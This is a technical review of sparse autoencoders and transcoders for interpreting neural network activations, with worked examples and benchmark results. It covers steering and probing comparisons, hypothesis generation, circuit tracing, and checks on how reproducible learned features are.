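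Three directions in a plane can't all be perpendicular, so the features interfere with each other. The interference is small if there are many units and few features are active at once. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.016. If 50 random features are active at equal strength, together they shift the reading along another direction by about 11% of one feature's strength, compared with about 100% if 4,096 are active.

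Dictionary learning relies on few features being active at once and on their contributions adding up. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, note that some researchers dispute that models store concepts in this linear way.

### From photographs to language models

Olshausen and Field (1996) learned a dictionary of patterns from small patches of natural photographs, such that each patch was roughly a sum of a few patterns. Although they hadn't specified edges in advance, the learned patterns were short, striped edges at particular places and angles, much like the ones that neurons early in the visual cortex respond to.

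Researchers later trained sparse autoencoders on images and again found edges. In 2023, two groups applied them to the activations of language models. In their review of this history, Peng and colleagues report that latents from a small one-layer model had narrow meanings such as "Arabic text" or "citations in scientific papers". Other researchers soon trained dictionaries on much larger models. In one of these models, a team at Anthropic found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge and used it to make a chatbot that mentioned the bridge in every answer.

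### Training a sparse autoencoder

The procedure has four steps.

1. Choose a model, a layer and a collection of texts.
2. Run the texts through the model and record the layer's activation at each token. A large dictionary may need billions of tokens.
3. Train the autoencoder to reconstruct these activations.
4. Select latents by some criterion, such as how well they predict an output of interest.

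An autoencoder has two parts. The encoder turns an activation **x**, with D numbers, into a list **z** of M latents. The decoder turns the latents back into an approximation **x̂** of the activation:

**z** = ReLU(W_enc(**x** − **b**_pre) + **b**_enc)

**x̂** = W_dec **z** + **b**_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The matrices W and the constants **b** start with arbitrary values, and training adjusts them. Each latent has a row of weights in W_enc, which determines when it is active, and a column in W_dec, which is its direction in the dictionary.

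M is usually larger than D, so without a further constraint the network could copy every activation exactly and find nothing of interest. One solution is to penalise the sum of the latents, known as the L1 penalty:

loss = ‖**x̂** − **x**‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. A larger λ sets more latents to zero. Designers usually fix the length of each direction at one. Otherwise, training could make the penalty negligible by making the latents tiny and the directions very long.

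The top-K version keeps the K largest latents, sets the rest to zero and minimises only the reconstruction error, with no penalty. Researchers introduced it for images in 2014, and *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) brought it to language models. Gemma Scope, a public collection of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models, uses a third version called JumpReLU, which learns a threshold for each latent and leaves values above it unchanged. Some latents may never become active, so developers often add a term to the loss to bring these "dead" latents into use.

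Jørgensen and Hansen treat a sparse autoencoder as a set of linear probes whose labels nobody knows yet. They take the decoder's directions as the features because the encoder's weights may also serve other purposes, such as cancelling signals that overlap with the feature.

### One activation and three latents

Suppose a dictionary has learned the three directions in the table above, the encoder uses the same numbers as its weights, and all the constants are zero. The model reads a question in French, with French at strength 5 and question at strength 1. The activation is

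**x** = 5 × (0.6, 0.8) + 1 × (0.8, −0.6) = (3.8, 3.4)

The encoder's weighted sums are

- French: 0.6 × 3.8 + 0.8 × 3.4 = 5
- Question: 0.8 × 3.8 − 0.6 × 3.4 = 1
- Code: −1 × 3.8 + 0 × 3.4 = −3.8, which ReLU sets to zero

Different constraints then give different latents:

| Constraint | French | Question | Code | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 1 | 0 | (3.8, 3.4) | 0 |
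| Top-K with K = 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 | (3, 4) | 1 |
| L1 penalty with λ = 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | (2.4, 3.2) | 2 |

The last row contains the values that minimise the L1 loss for this activation. Their loss is 2 + 2 × 4 = 10, compared with 12 for an exact reconstruction. The penalty removes the weak latent but also shrinks the strong one from 5 to 4. The top-K version avoids this shrinkage.

The overlap between code and the other two directions causes no error when code appears alone. At strength 2, code gives the activation (−2, 0). The sums are −1.2, −1.6 and 2, and ReLU sets the two negative ones to 0. But a program with French comments might have French at strength 5 and code at 2, which gives the activation (1, 4). The sums are then 3.8, −1.6 and −1, so after ReLU the encoder reads French as 3.8 instead of 5 and misses code.

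In practice, training also has to find the directions. Sparsity helps because reconstructing an activation from the wrong directions usually takes more latents. If the dictionary contained (1, 0) and (0, 1) instead, a plain French statement at strength 5 would need two latents, with values 3 and 4. The L1 penalty would be 7λ instead of 5λ, and a top-K dictionary with K = 1 couldn't reconstruct the statement's activation exactly.

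### Dictionary size and sparsity

Dictionaries have between two and over 100 times as many latents as the activation has dimensions, according to *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* (2026). A larger dictionary can reconstruct activations more accurately, and its latents tend to be more specific. Where a small dictionary has one latent for French, a large one might have separate latents for French recipes and French law.

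Size is also the main drawback of these dictionaries. Each activation vector in Gemma 2 9B, a model with about 9 billion weights, has 3,584 numbers, and the largest Gemma Scope dictionaries for it have about a million latents. The encoder and decoder together contain about 7.5 billion weights, nearly as many as the model, to describe only one layer. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) points out that because dictionaries are so large, few trained ones are public, and that researchers can't easily transfer one to another layer or model.

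Sparsity is usually reported as L0, the average number of latents active at once. If L0 is too high, the autoencoder can reconstruct activations well without finding meaningful directions. If L0 is too low, training may merge features that often occur together. Suppose most French texts in the collection are questions like the one in the example. A single latent for "French question" would reconstruct them exactly with a value of 5.1, while separate latents would need values of 5 and 1. Both versions of the loss would favour the merged latent.

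The best settings depend on the use, and nobody knows them in advance. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that dictionary size made little difference to probes trained on the latents, but that dictionaries with more active latents gave better probes. Jørgensen and Hansen found that sparsity made little difference when they used latents to change a model's output. Two training runs can produce different dictionaries even with the same settings and data.

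Rare features are a problem for an open-ended search. If a feature appears in one token out of a million, leaving it out barely changes the average reconstruction error, so training is unlikely to give it a latent. The dictionary may still partly capture the feature if it resembles others. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) describes a dictionary trained on photographs from nine of ten classes, leaving out the tench, a kind of fish. The researchers then included tench photographs when choosing latents for each class, and concluded that dictionaries may be able to detect concepts missing from their training data. A dictionary might therefore be able to detect the missing trucks too, but only if someone gave it an example of a truck.

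### Tests with concepts chosen in advance

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether dictionaries improve ordinary probes. They collected 113 yes/no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page or whether a name belongs to a basketball player. For each task, they recorded Gemma 2 9B's activations at the last token of each text and trained five kinds of classifier on those activations, usually with 1,024 training examples. They also passed the activations through Gemma Scope dictionaries, kept the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the "yes" and "no" texts, and trained a classifier on those latents.

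The researchers imitated someone who chooses the method that does best on validation data and then uses it on new data, because simply comparing the best scores would have favoured whichever side had more methods to try. Adding the dictionaries to the options slightly lowered the average AUC, even though they were chosen for 14 of the 113 tasks. They also gave no meaningful improvement when there were few training examples or when one answer was much rarer than the other. In direct comparisons with logistic regression, they did no better when some labels were wrong, and they often did worse when the test texts differed from the training texts.

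One latent illustrates the last problem. It detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English texts but only 0.64 after the researchers translated them into French. The latent represented the English phrase, which is narrower than the concept they wanted.

Earlier work at Anthropic took the largest value of each latent anywhere in the text and found a small advantage for dictionaries on one dataset. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, the share of tasks on which dictionaries beat the baselines rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% once they gave the baselines a better way of combining tokens.

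Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested both detection and steering (changing activations so that the model's output contains a concept). They used two Gemma 2 models, two layers in each, and 500 concepts per layer. The concepts came from the published labels of Gemma Scope latents, so each had a latent that was supposed to represent it. For each concept, a language model wrote 144 training texts and about 72 test texts. The test texts included misleading ones that used a related word in another sense. For steering, another language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a low rating on any of them pulls it down sharply.

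| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| Difference of averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |
| Latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Latent chosen with the training texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |

The difference of averages is the mean activation for texts that contain the concept minus the mean for texts that don't. A classification image uses the same arithmetic. This simple method did better than the dictionaries on both tests.

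The last two rows suggest that the labels cause much of the failure in detection. When Wu and colleagues used 144 labelled texts per concept to pick the best latent, instead of relying on the published labels, the AUC rose from 0.695 to 0.917. They acknowledge that automatic labelling tends to describe individual words and miss more abstract properties. Picking latents this way didn't improve steering. The linear probe was also among the best at detection and the worst at steering, which is another example of the difference between information that can be read from a model and information that affects its output.

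After these results, a team at Google DeepMind announced that it would give research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

Jørgensen and Hansen argue that the steering results underrated dictionaries. They labelled latents using posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, where users tag posts with topics such as "baseball". For each latent and tag, they measured how well the latent's activity predicted the tag, and they kept the 50 best matches after removing rare tags and latents that seemed to have little influence on the output. With posts from several of the site's forums, steering came close to the score that Wu and colleagues reported for LoRA but remained below prompting. Removing the filter for influence on the output had only a modest effect.

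This comparison is inexact because the LoRA score came from a different set of concepts. The tags also seem to have been easier, since scores for prompting rose too. But easier tags alone don't explain why steering with latents improved more than prompting did on the part of the rating that measures whether the concept appears. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering controlled damage to the model, and think it is more useful for checking what a latent does than for running a product.

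### Discovery as a different task

Peng and colleagues accept most of the negative results but think the tests measure the wrong thing, because the researcher supplies the concept in both detection and steering. They argue that dictionaries are most useful for finding concepts.

They give two reasons for dictionaries' poor performance on known concepts. First, a dictionary's latents can't contain more information about a token than the activation the encoder computed them from, so a probe on the latents starts at a disadvantage to a probe on the activation. Second, developers train language models to follow instructions, which makes prompting hard to beat as a way to steer them.

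An unreliable latent also does less harm when it is used to search for ideas than when it is used as a detector. If a latent for surprise misses half of all surprising headlines, a detector based on it will miss them too. But a researcher who only wants an idea can notice that the latent predicts clicks, guess that surprise matters, and test the guess on new headlines labeled directly for surprise. The test doesn't use the latent, so if the latent was misleading, the guess will probably fail the test.

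### Hypotheses about headlines and speeches

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) use a learned dictionary to generate hypotheses about what predicts an outcome. They start with texts that each have an outcome, such as whether a headline got more clicks than another for the same article. An embedding model turns each text into 1,536 numbers, and they train a top-K dictionary on these. They then fit a regression that predicts the outcome from the latents, with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, and adjust the penalty until exactly 20 latents have nonzero weights. A language model describes each of these 20 latents, and each description becomes a hypothesis.

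The regression selects latents, but the researcher wants descriptions that predict the outcome. Movva and colleagues prove a bound that connects the two. Let S be the difference in the average outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1, between texts with and without a property. Then

S(description) ≥ S(latent) − δ

δ = (1 − min(precision, recall)) / min(P(description doesn't apply), P(latent inactive))

Here, precision is how often the latent is active when the description applies, and recall is how often the description applies when the latent is active. Suppose a latent has S = 0.25, the latent and its description each apply to 10% of texts, and precision and recall are both 0.9. Then δ is 0.11, and the description must have an S of at least 0.14. If precision and recall are only 0.75, δ is 0.28, which is larger than the latent's S, so the bound guarantees nothing. Most of the effects found for headlines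 were smaller than in this example, between 0.1 and 0.2, so tests on new texts are more informative than the bound.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* reports such tests on headlines, restaurant reviews and speeches in the US Congress. A language model marked which hypotheses applied to each new text. A regression on all 20 hypotheses for each dataset then showed which still predicted the outcome after a correction for multiple tests. Of the 60 hypotheses, 45 passed, compared with 24, 23 and 20 for three competing methods, which used topic models, language models or a specially trained network. Headlines that mentioned surprise or shock were 16 percentage points more likely to win, and headlines that contained a question for the reader were 12 points less likely.

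The method also added to earlier research on the same data. For headlines, five hypotheses from an earlier study predicted the winner with an AUC of 0.59, and adding the 15 successful new ones raised this to 0.70. For speeches, a well-known list of 300 partisan phrases predicted the speaker's party with an AUC of 0.61, and adding 33 hypotheses from a longer run raised this to 0.74. The phrase "oil companies" was typical of Democrats, for example, and the corresponding hypothesis was, more specifically, that the speaker criticised oil companies.

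The search was fast and cheap because the dictionary processed every text at once and the language model described only the selected latents. On 200,000 restaurant reviews, it took about 20 minutes and cost about a dollar. Movva and colleagues estimate that either of two competing methods would have taken 78 hours and cost more than $500.

These experiments explain clicks, ratings and party membership, not the behaviour of a network. Researchers could study a network with the same procedure by replacing the clicks with the network's decisions, and Peng and colleagues suggest doing this to find what influences language models that screen job applicants. But the procedure would find only correlations. In the network trained on pictures with veterinary logos, a latent for whiskers might predict the answer "cat" as well as a latent for the logo does. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured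 Data* (2025) recommends treating each latent as a hypothesis and using statistical tests designed for many hypotheses at once. These tests reduce false positives but can't show whether the network relies on the whiskers or the logo.

### How a model rhymes and adds

Changing the latents can separate them. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) combined a dictionary with experiments that changed its latents in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model. They used a transcoder, a close relative of a sparse autoencoder, with 30 million latents across all the layers. A transcoder learns to predict the output of a layer's units instead of reconstructing the activation it receives, so its latents can replace part of the model's computation. For a given prompt, they traced which latents influenced other latents and the final answer.

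In one case, the model was given a line ending in "grab it" and completed the rhyming couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". Latents for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the second line had begun, although the researchers had expected the model to choose the rhyme only when it reached the end of the line. Suppressing the "rabbit" latents changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. The researchers then activated latents for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the chosen word 70% of the time. Changing the latents at other positions had no effect.

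In another case, the model added 36 and 59. The researchers ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted when each latent was active. Some latents tracked the approximate size of the numbers, while others tracked only their last digits. One was active when a number ending in 6 was added to a number ending in 9, and it promoted answers ending in 5. The model combined the approximate size with the last digit to get 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, as taught in school.

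The latent for 6 plus 9 was also active in ordinary documents, including tables of astronomical measurements and lists of academic references. In one reference, the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began, gives 1995. When the researchers replaced this latent with one for 9 plus 9, the model predicted 1998. People can describe this feature in words, but they probably wouldn't have thought to test for it in a bibliography.

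These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they found latents for planned words in only about half of the poems. The transcoder reproduces the model imperfectly and doesn't explain why the model attends to some earlier words and not others. Other groups have taken up the method, and Neuronpedia, a website for exploring latents, has published replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI.

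### Objections to the distinction

Peng and colleagues discuss the objection that acting on known concepts may matter more than discovering unknown ones. A company that wants to block requests for help with weapons already knows what it is looking for, and a probe or a prompt may serve it better than a dictionary. They reply that many questions in auditing, medicine and social science begin without a known concept. This seems right, but the value of dictionaries then depends on how often a search finds something people can use, and two successful applications are too few to establish that.

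They also acknowledge that the division between known and unknown concepts may be too neat. Jørgensen and Hansen's results suggest that dictionaries can do reasonably well with known concepts when someone carefully matches latents to labels. Researchers have tested discovery less thoroughly than detection. The main comparison with other methods comes from Movva and Peng, who also lead the paper that makes the argument. The rhyme and addition studies didn't compare the transcoder with a simpler discovery method.

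Kantamneni and colleagues made such a comparison on a small scale. One of their tasks was to distinguish ChatGPT's text from human text. A latent active mostly on punctuation separated the two with an AUC of 0.82, which led the researchers to notice a cue nobody had thought of beforehand: the ChatGPT texts usually ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space. But when they ran an ordinary logistic regression probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text, it also responded most strongly to punctuation, so they could have found the cue without a dictionary.

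The dictionary had a clearer advantage on a set of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. A latent for ungrammatical text seemed to conflict with many of the labels, and a majority vote of three language models judged 25% of the labels wrong. Logistic regression also exposed such errors, but the latent was considerably more accurate on the mislabelled sentences, presumably because its direction was learned without the faulty labels. Kantamneni and colleagues note that a probe gives only one direction, while a dictionary can separate several cues that predict the same label. This would matter most where no single cue is as obvious as a full stop.

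Both examples of discovery in Peng and colleagues' argument involve properties that people could easily describe once they saw them. The headline procedure requires this because it tests descriptions of latents, not the latents themselves. If a latent predicts clicks but no description fits it, the hypothesis will probably fail and the researcher will discard the latent. The dictionary still contains the latent's direction and the texts that activate it, so an investigator looking for unnamed features would have to keep such latents.

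## Checking whether dictionary features belong to the model

A latent that no description fits might represent an unnamed feature of the model, or it might be a by-product of the dictionary's training. An investigator can test a latent labelled "French" on French texts. If a latent has no label, they can still look for the signs that each common dictionary fault leaves, because this doesn't require knowing what the latent means.

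### Latents that change with the random seed

A value called the seed determines the random numbers that dictionary training starts from. If the latents correspond to features of the model, two training runs that differ only in the seed should find mostly the same latents.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that many latents in one dictionary have no close match in another. They paired the latents of two dictionaries to maximize the average cosine similarity between partners, once using encoder weights and once using decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. By this measure, 42% of latents were shared between dictionaries of about 32,000 latents for Pythia-160M, a small language model, and 30% between dictionaries of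 about 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B.

A cosine of 0.7 is far above chance. In Pythia's 768 dimensions, the closest of 32,000 random directions would typically have a cosine of about 0.15. Weaker agreement is harder to interpret, so *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* compares every score with the score for random dictionaries. With limited computation, reconstruction could look finished while the similarity between runs was still within 1.5% of the random score.

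Using larger dictionaries or allowing more latents to be active at once reduced the overlap between runs, and training for longer increased it. Dictionaries trained with an L1 penalty overlapped more than top-K ones. Even with nine runs, about 35% of the latents in a typical Pythia dictionary appeared in none of the other dictionaries. Some of these had clear meanings, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, so a single run can miss features that people would recognise.

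Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2. They used a looser rule, counting a latent as recurring in another dictionary if it had a decoder cosine of at least 0.7 with any latent there. On average, a latent recurred in about 75% of the other runs, but most latents recurred either nearly always or almost never. Removing the recurring latents damaged reconstruction and next-word prediction far more than removing four times as many of the others. The researchers chose that ratio because the others were active less often.

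The latents that didn't recur mostly responded to word fragments, punctuation and similar surface details. They differed individually from run to run, but as a group they covered much the same subspace each time. As in covariance analysis, the data may determine a subspace without determining the directions within it.

Even a direction that recurs may not have the same effect on the model. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, removed a latent's contribution from a layer of an image network and recorded the change δ in the network's output. He then did the same with the latent's partner from another run, which gave a change δ′, and computed

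error = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²

where the sums run over a set of images. A pair passed if the error was at most 0.25. In three combinations of network, layer and dictionary size, 12%, 41% and 70% of pairs passed. No pair passed when the second dictionary had random directions, or when Li shuffled the partners.

In the setting with the fewest passes, 208 of the 512 pairs whose encoder and decoder cosines both exceeded 0.7 still failed. To pass, two latents must also be active in the same places and to the same degree. If their directions are identical and their overall strengths are equal, the error at the layer itself is 2 − 2ρ, where ρ is the cosine between their activations across all image patches. In that case, ρ must be at least 0.875 for the pair to pass.

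### Making dictionaries repeatable

In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) proposed a dictionary whose directions must be weighted averages of real activations, with a small deviation allowed. To make this practical, they built the averages from 32,000 cluster centres instead of every activation. On the image network DINOv2, matched latents from different runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.93, compared with 0.54 for a top-K dictionary, and reconstruction was almost as good.

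*Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) traced this agreement to the starting point. Every archetypal run began with the same cluster centres as its directions, so the dictionaries were identical before training. When ordinary dictionaries were given the same start, the distance between runs (one minus the average cosine) was 0.068, lower than the 0.243 for the archetypal version. When both types started from random directions on Pythia-160M, the archetypal runs converged more slowly. After 50 million tokens, their distance was about 0.35, compared with 0.17 for ordinary runs.

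These tests used one class of photographs and one layer of one language model, but they show that the original comparison was unfair. They don't address Fel and colleagues' other results. In one of these, the networks processed collages of known objects, and archetypal latents identified the objects in DINOv2's activations with 94% accuracy, compared with 81% for top-K latents.

*Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) changes how training calculates the latents. An ordinary encoder estimates them in one step, and errors in that estimate affect the next update to the dictionary's directions. The new method instead solves for a good sparse set of latents for each input before updating the directions. It also discourages similar directions from being active together, because training otherwise produced thousands of near-duplicates.

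Across four small vision and language models, the average cosine between matched directions was 0.84, and the average correlation between matched latents' activations was 0.78. The gain over the best competing method was only 1.9% for directions but 13.3% for activations. Some of the additional recurring latents were more specific. For example, an ordinary dictionary for the image network CLIP had one latent for beer bottles, while the new one had several, for details such as bottle necks and bubbles. The method takes more computation, and Choi and colleagues haven't tested it on models with billions of weights.

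### General latents with gaps

Absorption occurs when a latent for a specific concept activates in place of a more general one on some inputs. In an example that Paulo and Belrose cite from Chanin and colleagues, a latent for words that start with L may stay inactive on "lion" because "lion" has its own latent.

Suppose a model represents "starts with L" along (1, 0) and "lion" along (0, 1). The word "lamp" gives the activation (1, 0), and "lion", which has both features, gives (1, 1). A dictionary with the true directions needs two latents for "lion". A dictionary that replaces (0, 1) with the merged direction (0.71, 0.71) needs only one:

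| Word | Activation | True directions | Merged "lion" direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| lamp | (1, 0) | L = 1 | L = 1 |
| lion | (1, 1) | L = 1, lion = 1 | L = 0, lion = 1.41 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct both words exactly, but the merged one has fewer active latents and a smaller L1 penalty on "lion" (1.41 instead of 2). An encoder can produce the merged dictionary's activations by giving the L latent the weights (1, −1), which cancel on "lion". The model never represents "lion" without "starts with L", since the word always starts with L. If it did, the merged direction would fail, because reconstructing (0, 1) would require a negative amount of the L latent.

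An investigator who removes the L latent will see no effect on "lion" and may wrongly conclude that the model ignores the word's first letter. With labels, this fault is easy to find because the words the latent misses have something in common. Without labels, one can look for two latents whose directions overlap (here the cosine is 0.71) but that are rarely active together. Measuring the activation along the general latent's decoder direction can also detect the feature in words the latent misses, and here it gives 1 for both words.

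*Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) also describes a softer form of absorption. In one of its examples, "tennis" is the general concept and "tennis racket" the specific one. If we use the same directions as before for these two concepts and the racket has a strength of only 0.4, the activation is (1, 0.4), and the merged dictionary gives the tennis latent a value of 0.6 and the racket latent 0.57. The tennis latent weakens as the model represents the racket more strongly, falling to 0.2 at a racket strength of 0.8.

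Grandien and colleagues therefore checked whether the general latent was active whenever the specific one was, whether it was at least as strong, and whether their activations rose together. They applied these and other tests to several kinds of dictionary trained on images. The latents generally provided a basis for sensible hierarchies, but both forms of absorption systematically reduced their quality.

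### Directions tilted by the sparsity setting

A sparsity setting that is too strict can merge two features, as in the earlier example of French and questions. It can also tilt a latent's direction slightly towards a feature that often occurs with it, which is harder to notice.

Suppose "recipe" has the direction (1, 0) and "French" has (0, 1), both at strength 1. Of 100 recipes, 80 are in English and 20 in French, and most French texts are not recipes. The dictionary has one latent for each feature but allows only one active latent per text. If the recipe latent handles the French recipes, the angle θ that minimises its squared error satisfies

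tan 2θ = 2q/p

where p is the number of English recipes and q the number of French ones. Here θ is about 13 degrees, so the learned direction is (0.97, 0.23). The tilt reduces the total squared error on the 100 recipes from 20 to about 15, but anyone who uses this latent to steer the model towards recipes will also push it towards French.

Allowing more active latents can lead to a different mistake. With two active latents per text, the direction (0.97, −0.23) also allows perfect reconstruction, because a small amount of the French latent can cancel the tilt. A top-K dictionary has no penalty on latent size to discourage this.

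An investigator can test for tilting by retraining the dictionary with a different number of active latents or a different mixture of texts. If half of the recipes were French, the tilt in the example would grow to 32 degrees. A direction that doesn't depend on which features occur together should stay about the same.

Even with the correct size and sparsity, a dictionary can fail to recover the true features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested dictionaries with these settings on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at once. When all features were equally common, a top-K dictionary recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, which limits the number of active latents across a batch of inputs rather than for each input, recovered only three features, although it reconstructed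 about two thirds of the variance.

When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, all four types of dictionary explained about 71% of the variance. But the top-K dictionary recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common. This was a hard test, because 20 random features in 100 dimensions shift the reading along another direction by about 45% of one feature's strength. In Choi and colleagues' synthetic data, which had 60 active features in 768 dimensions, the shift is about 28%. Ordinary dictionaries did well on that data when the dictionary was small and the features were about equally common, but poorly otherwise.

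### Dictionaries made from random parts

Heap and colleagues (2025, cited by Gerasimov and colleagues) trained dictionaries on language models with random weights and still got plausible automatic descriptions of the latents. Even an untrained network passes on information about which word it received, so a dictionary may find latents for particular words. These latents reflect the text more than anything the model has learned. An investigator can therefore train a second dictionary on a randomised copy of the network and treat any latent that appears in both with suspicion.

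Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network but randomised parts of the dictionary. They fixed the decoder's directions at random values, fixed the encoder's weights at random values, or let the directions change only as long as each kept a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. For one layer of Gemma 2 2B and a BatchTopK dictionary of about 74,000 latents, the averages over three runs were as follows:

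| Test | Fully trained | Directions near random start | Random directions | Random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Probe on the best latent (accuracy) | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Probe on the best five latents (accuracy) | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Editing facts by changing latents | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Automatic descriptions were also almost as accurate for the dictionary whose directions were near their random starting values (0.88) as for the fully trained one (0.90). Korznikov and colleagues conclude that passing these tests doesn't show that a dictionary has found meaningful features. They present this as a criticism of the tests, not of dictionaries.

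The results support a criticism of the tests, but the "random" baselines were only partly random. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that starting point, which is far closer than expected by chance in 2,304 dimensions. The dictionary with fixed random directions still learned its encoder, which determines when each latent is active. No single baseline matched the trained dictionary on every test. The trained dictionaries explained significantly more variance in every comparison and did significantly better in about two thirds of the probing and editing tests.

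The tests are also imprecise. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, repeated common tests on an unchanged dictionary for the same layer of the same model. On the one-latent probing test, two single scores had to differ by 0.035 for the difference to be reliable, so the gap of 0.03 between trained and random directions might be noise. With five latents, the gap of 0.05 exceeded the threshold of 0.012. Two other tests in the same collection, which Korznikov and colleagues didn't use, could give a dictionary lower scores the longer it trained.

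Trained latents have a clearer advantage when each must match a concept on its own. *SAE-Audit* (2026) chose the best latent for each of a range of clinical trial attributes using half of the trials, then tested it on the rest. The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect detector, was 0.40 for trained latents, 0.22 for random directions and 0.14 for individual units. But a probe that predicted whether a trial would be completed was only 1.8 percentage points more accurate with the trained dictionary (uncertainty range −1.2 to 4.9). Random directions can preserve much of the information without separating it into useful parts, and a probe can recover it by combining directions.

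### Assumptions about geometry

A dictionary describes features using directions, and a single feature may need more than one. Suppose a model represents the time of year as a position on a circle. Four latents that point up, down, left and right can reconstruct every date exactly. Four latents turned by 45 degrees can do it equally well, so different runs may find different latents even though the circle is the same. Gerasimov and colleagues cite a similar argument by Bhalla and colleagues, and it would fit the finding by Gerasimov's group that subspaces recur when individual latents don't. If several latents seem to divide up a continuous range, an investigator should examine them together.

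The encoder in a standard sparse autoencoder also restricts each latent to being active on one side of a flat boundary. If a model represents formality along a single line, one latent can respond to texts above a certain level and another to texts below it, but none can respond only to moderately formal texts. So if the model uses something like "moderately formal" as a separate feature in a later layer, a dictionary for the earlier layer won't have a latent for it.

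Squared error also favours strong features over weak ones. A feature that appears in 1% of tokens at strength 1 contributes a hundred times as much to the loss as an equally common feature at strength 0.1, regardless of how much either affects the output. A property present to some degree in every text is also a poor fit for a sparse dictionary.

Archetypal dictionaries are biased towards whatever most activations share, because their directions are weighted averages of activations. If every activation contains the same constant part, every direction does too. Brzozowski and Chung found that the cluster centres had an average cosine of 0.30 in DINOv2 and 0.36 in Pythia, and that both values fell to about zero after they subtracted the mean activation. Without this subtraction, two dictionaries can seem to agree because their directions share the mean.

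### Whether there is one right dictionary

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives conditions under which the choice of dictionary isn't arbitrary. Peng and colleagues assume that each activation is a sum of at most K of M directions, that these directions don't overlap too much, and that every combination of K features occurs with sufficiently varied strengths. They prove that no exact dictionary can then use fewer than K features per input, and that any exact dictionary with fewer than M directions must use at least 2K features for some inputs. They call the M features atomic.

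The paper illustrates the idea with someone who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree". Using one word instead of two is shorter, but to describe a tree on its own, the person then needs another word meaning "no sidewalk". The theorem assumes that all combinations of features occur. That assumption fails when one feature always implies another, so the theorem doesn't rule out the merged "lion" direction. A further theorem covers such hierarchies by extending a weaker result about which features a dictionary recovers.

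According to the theory, a dictionary that is too small should find the most common atomic features, and larger ones should keep these and add rarer ones. The researchers tested this on two text-embedding models, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the latents in a dictionary of 4,096 had matches at all five larger sizes. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their latents. For principal components, the shared fraction was usually zero and never above 15%.

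These figures and the 30% that Paulo and Belrose found measure different things, so they don't necessarily conflict. Seventy percent of 4,096 latents is about 2,900, or only 2% of the largest dictionary. The common features could be very stable while most of the latents in a large dictionary varied from run to run.

The theory also predicts that a sufficiently large dictionary will recover both general and specific features. For word prefixes, places and species, recovery at every level of generality was best at one of the two largest dictionary sizes. Some general features became harder to find as the dictionary grew, then became easier to find again as it grew further. This suggests that a larger dictionary may repair some of the gaps that absorption causes, though Peng and colleagues stress that the sparsity must also be right. It is still unknown whether this works for the image dictionaries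 that Grandien and colleagues studied.

### What the dictionary leaves out

The difference between an activation and its reconstruction, **x** − **x̂**, may contain features too, and a search through the latents can't find anything that exists only in this error. The trained dictionary in Korznikov and colleagues' table explains 85% of the variance, but the typical length of its error is still √0.15, or 39%, of the typical distance between an activation and the mean.

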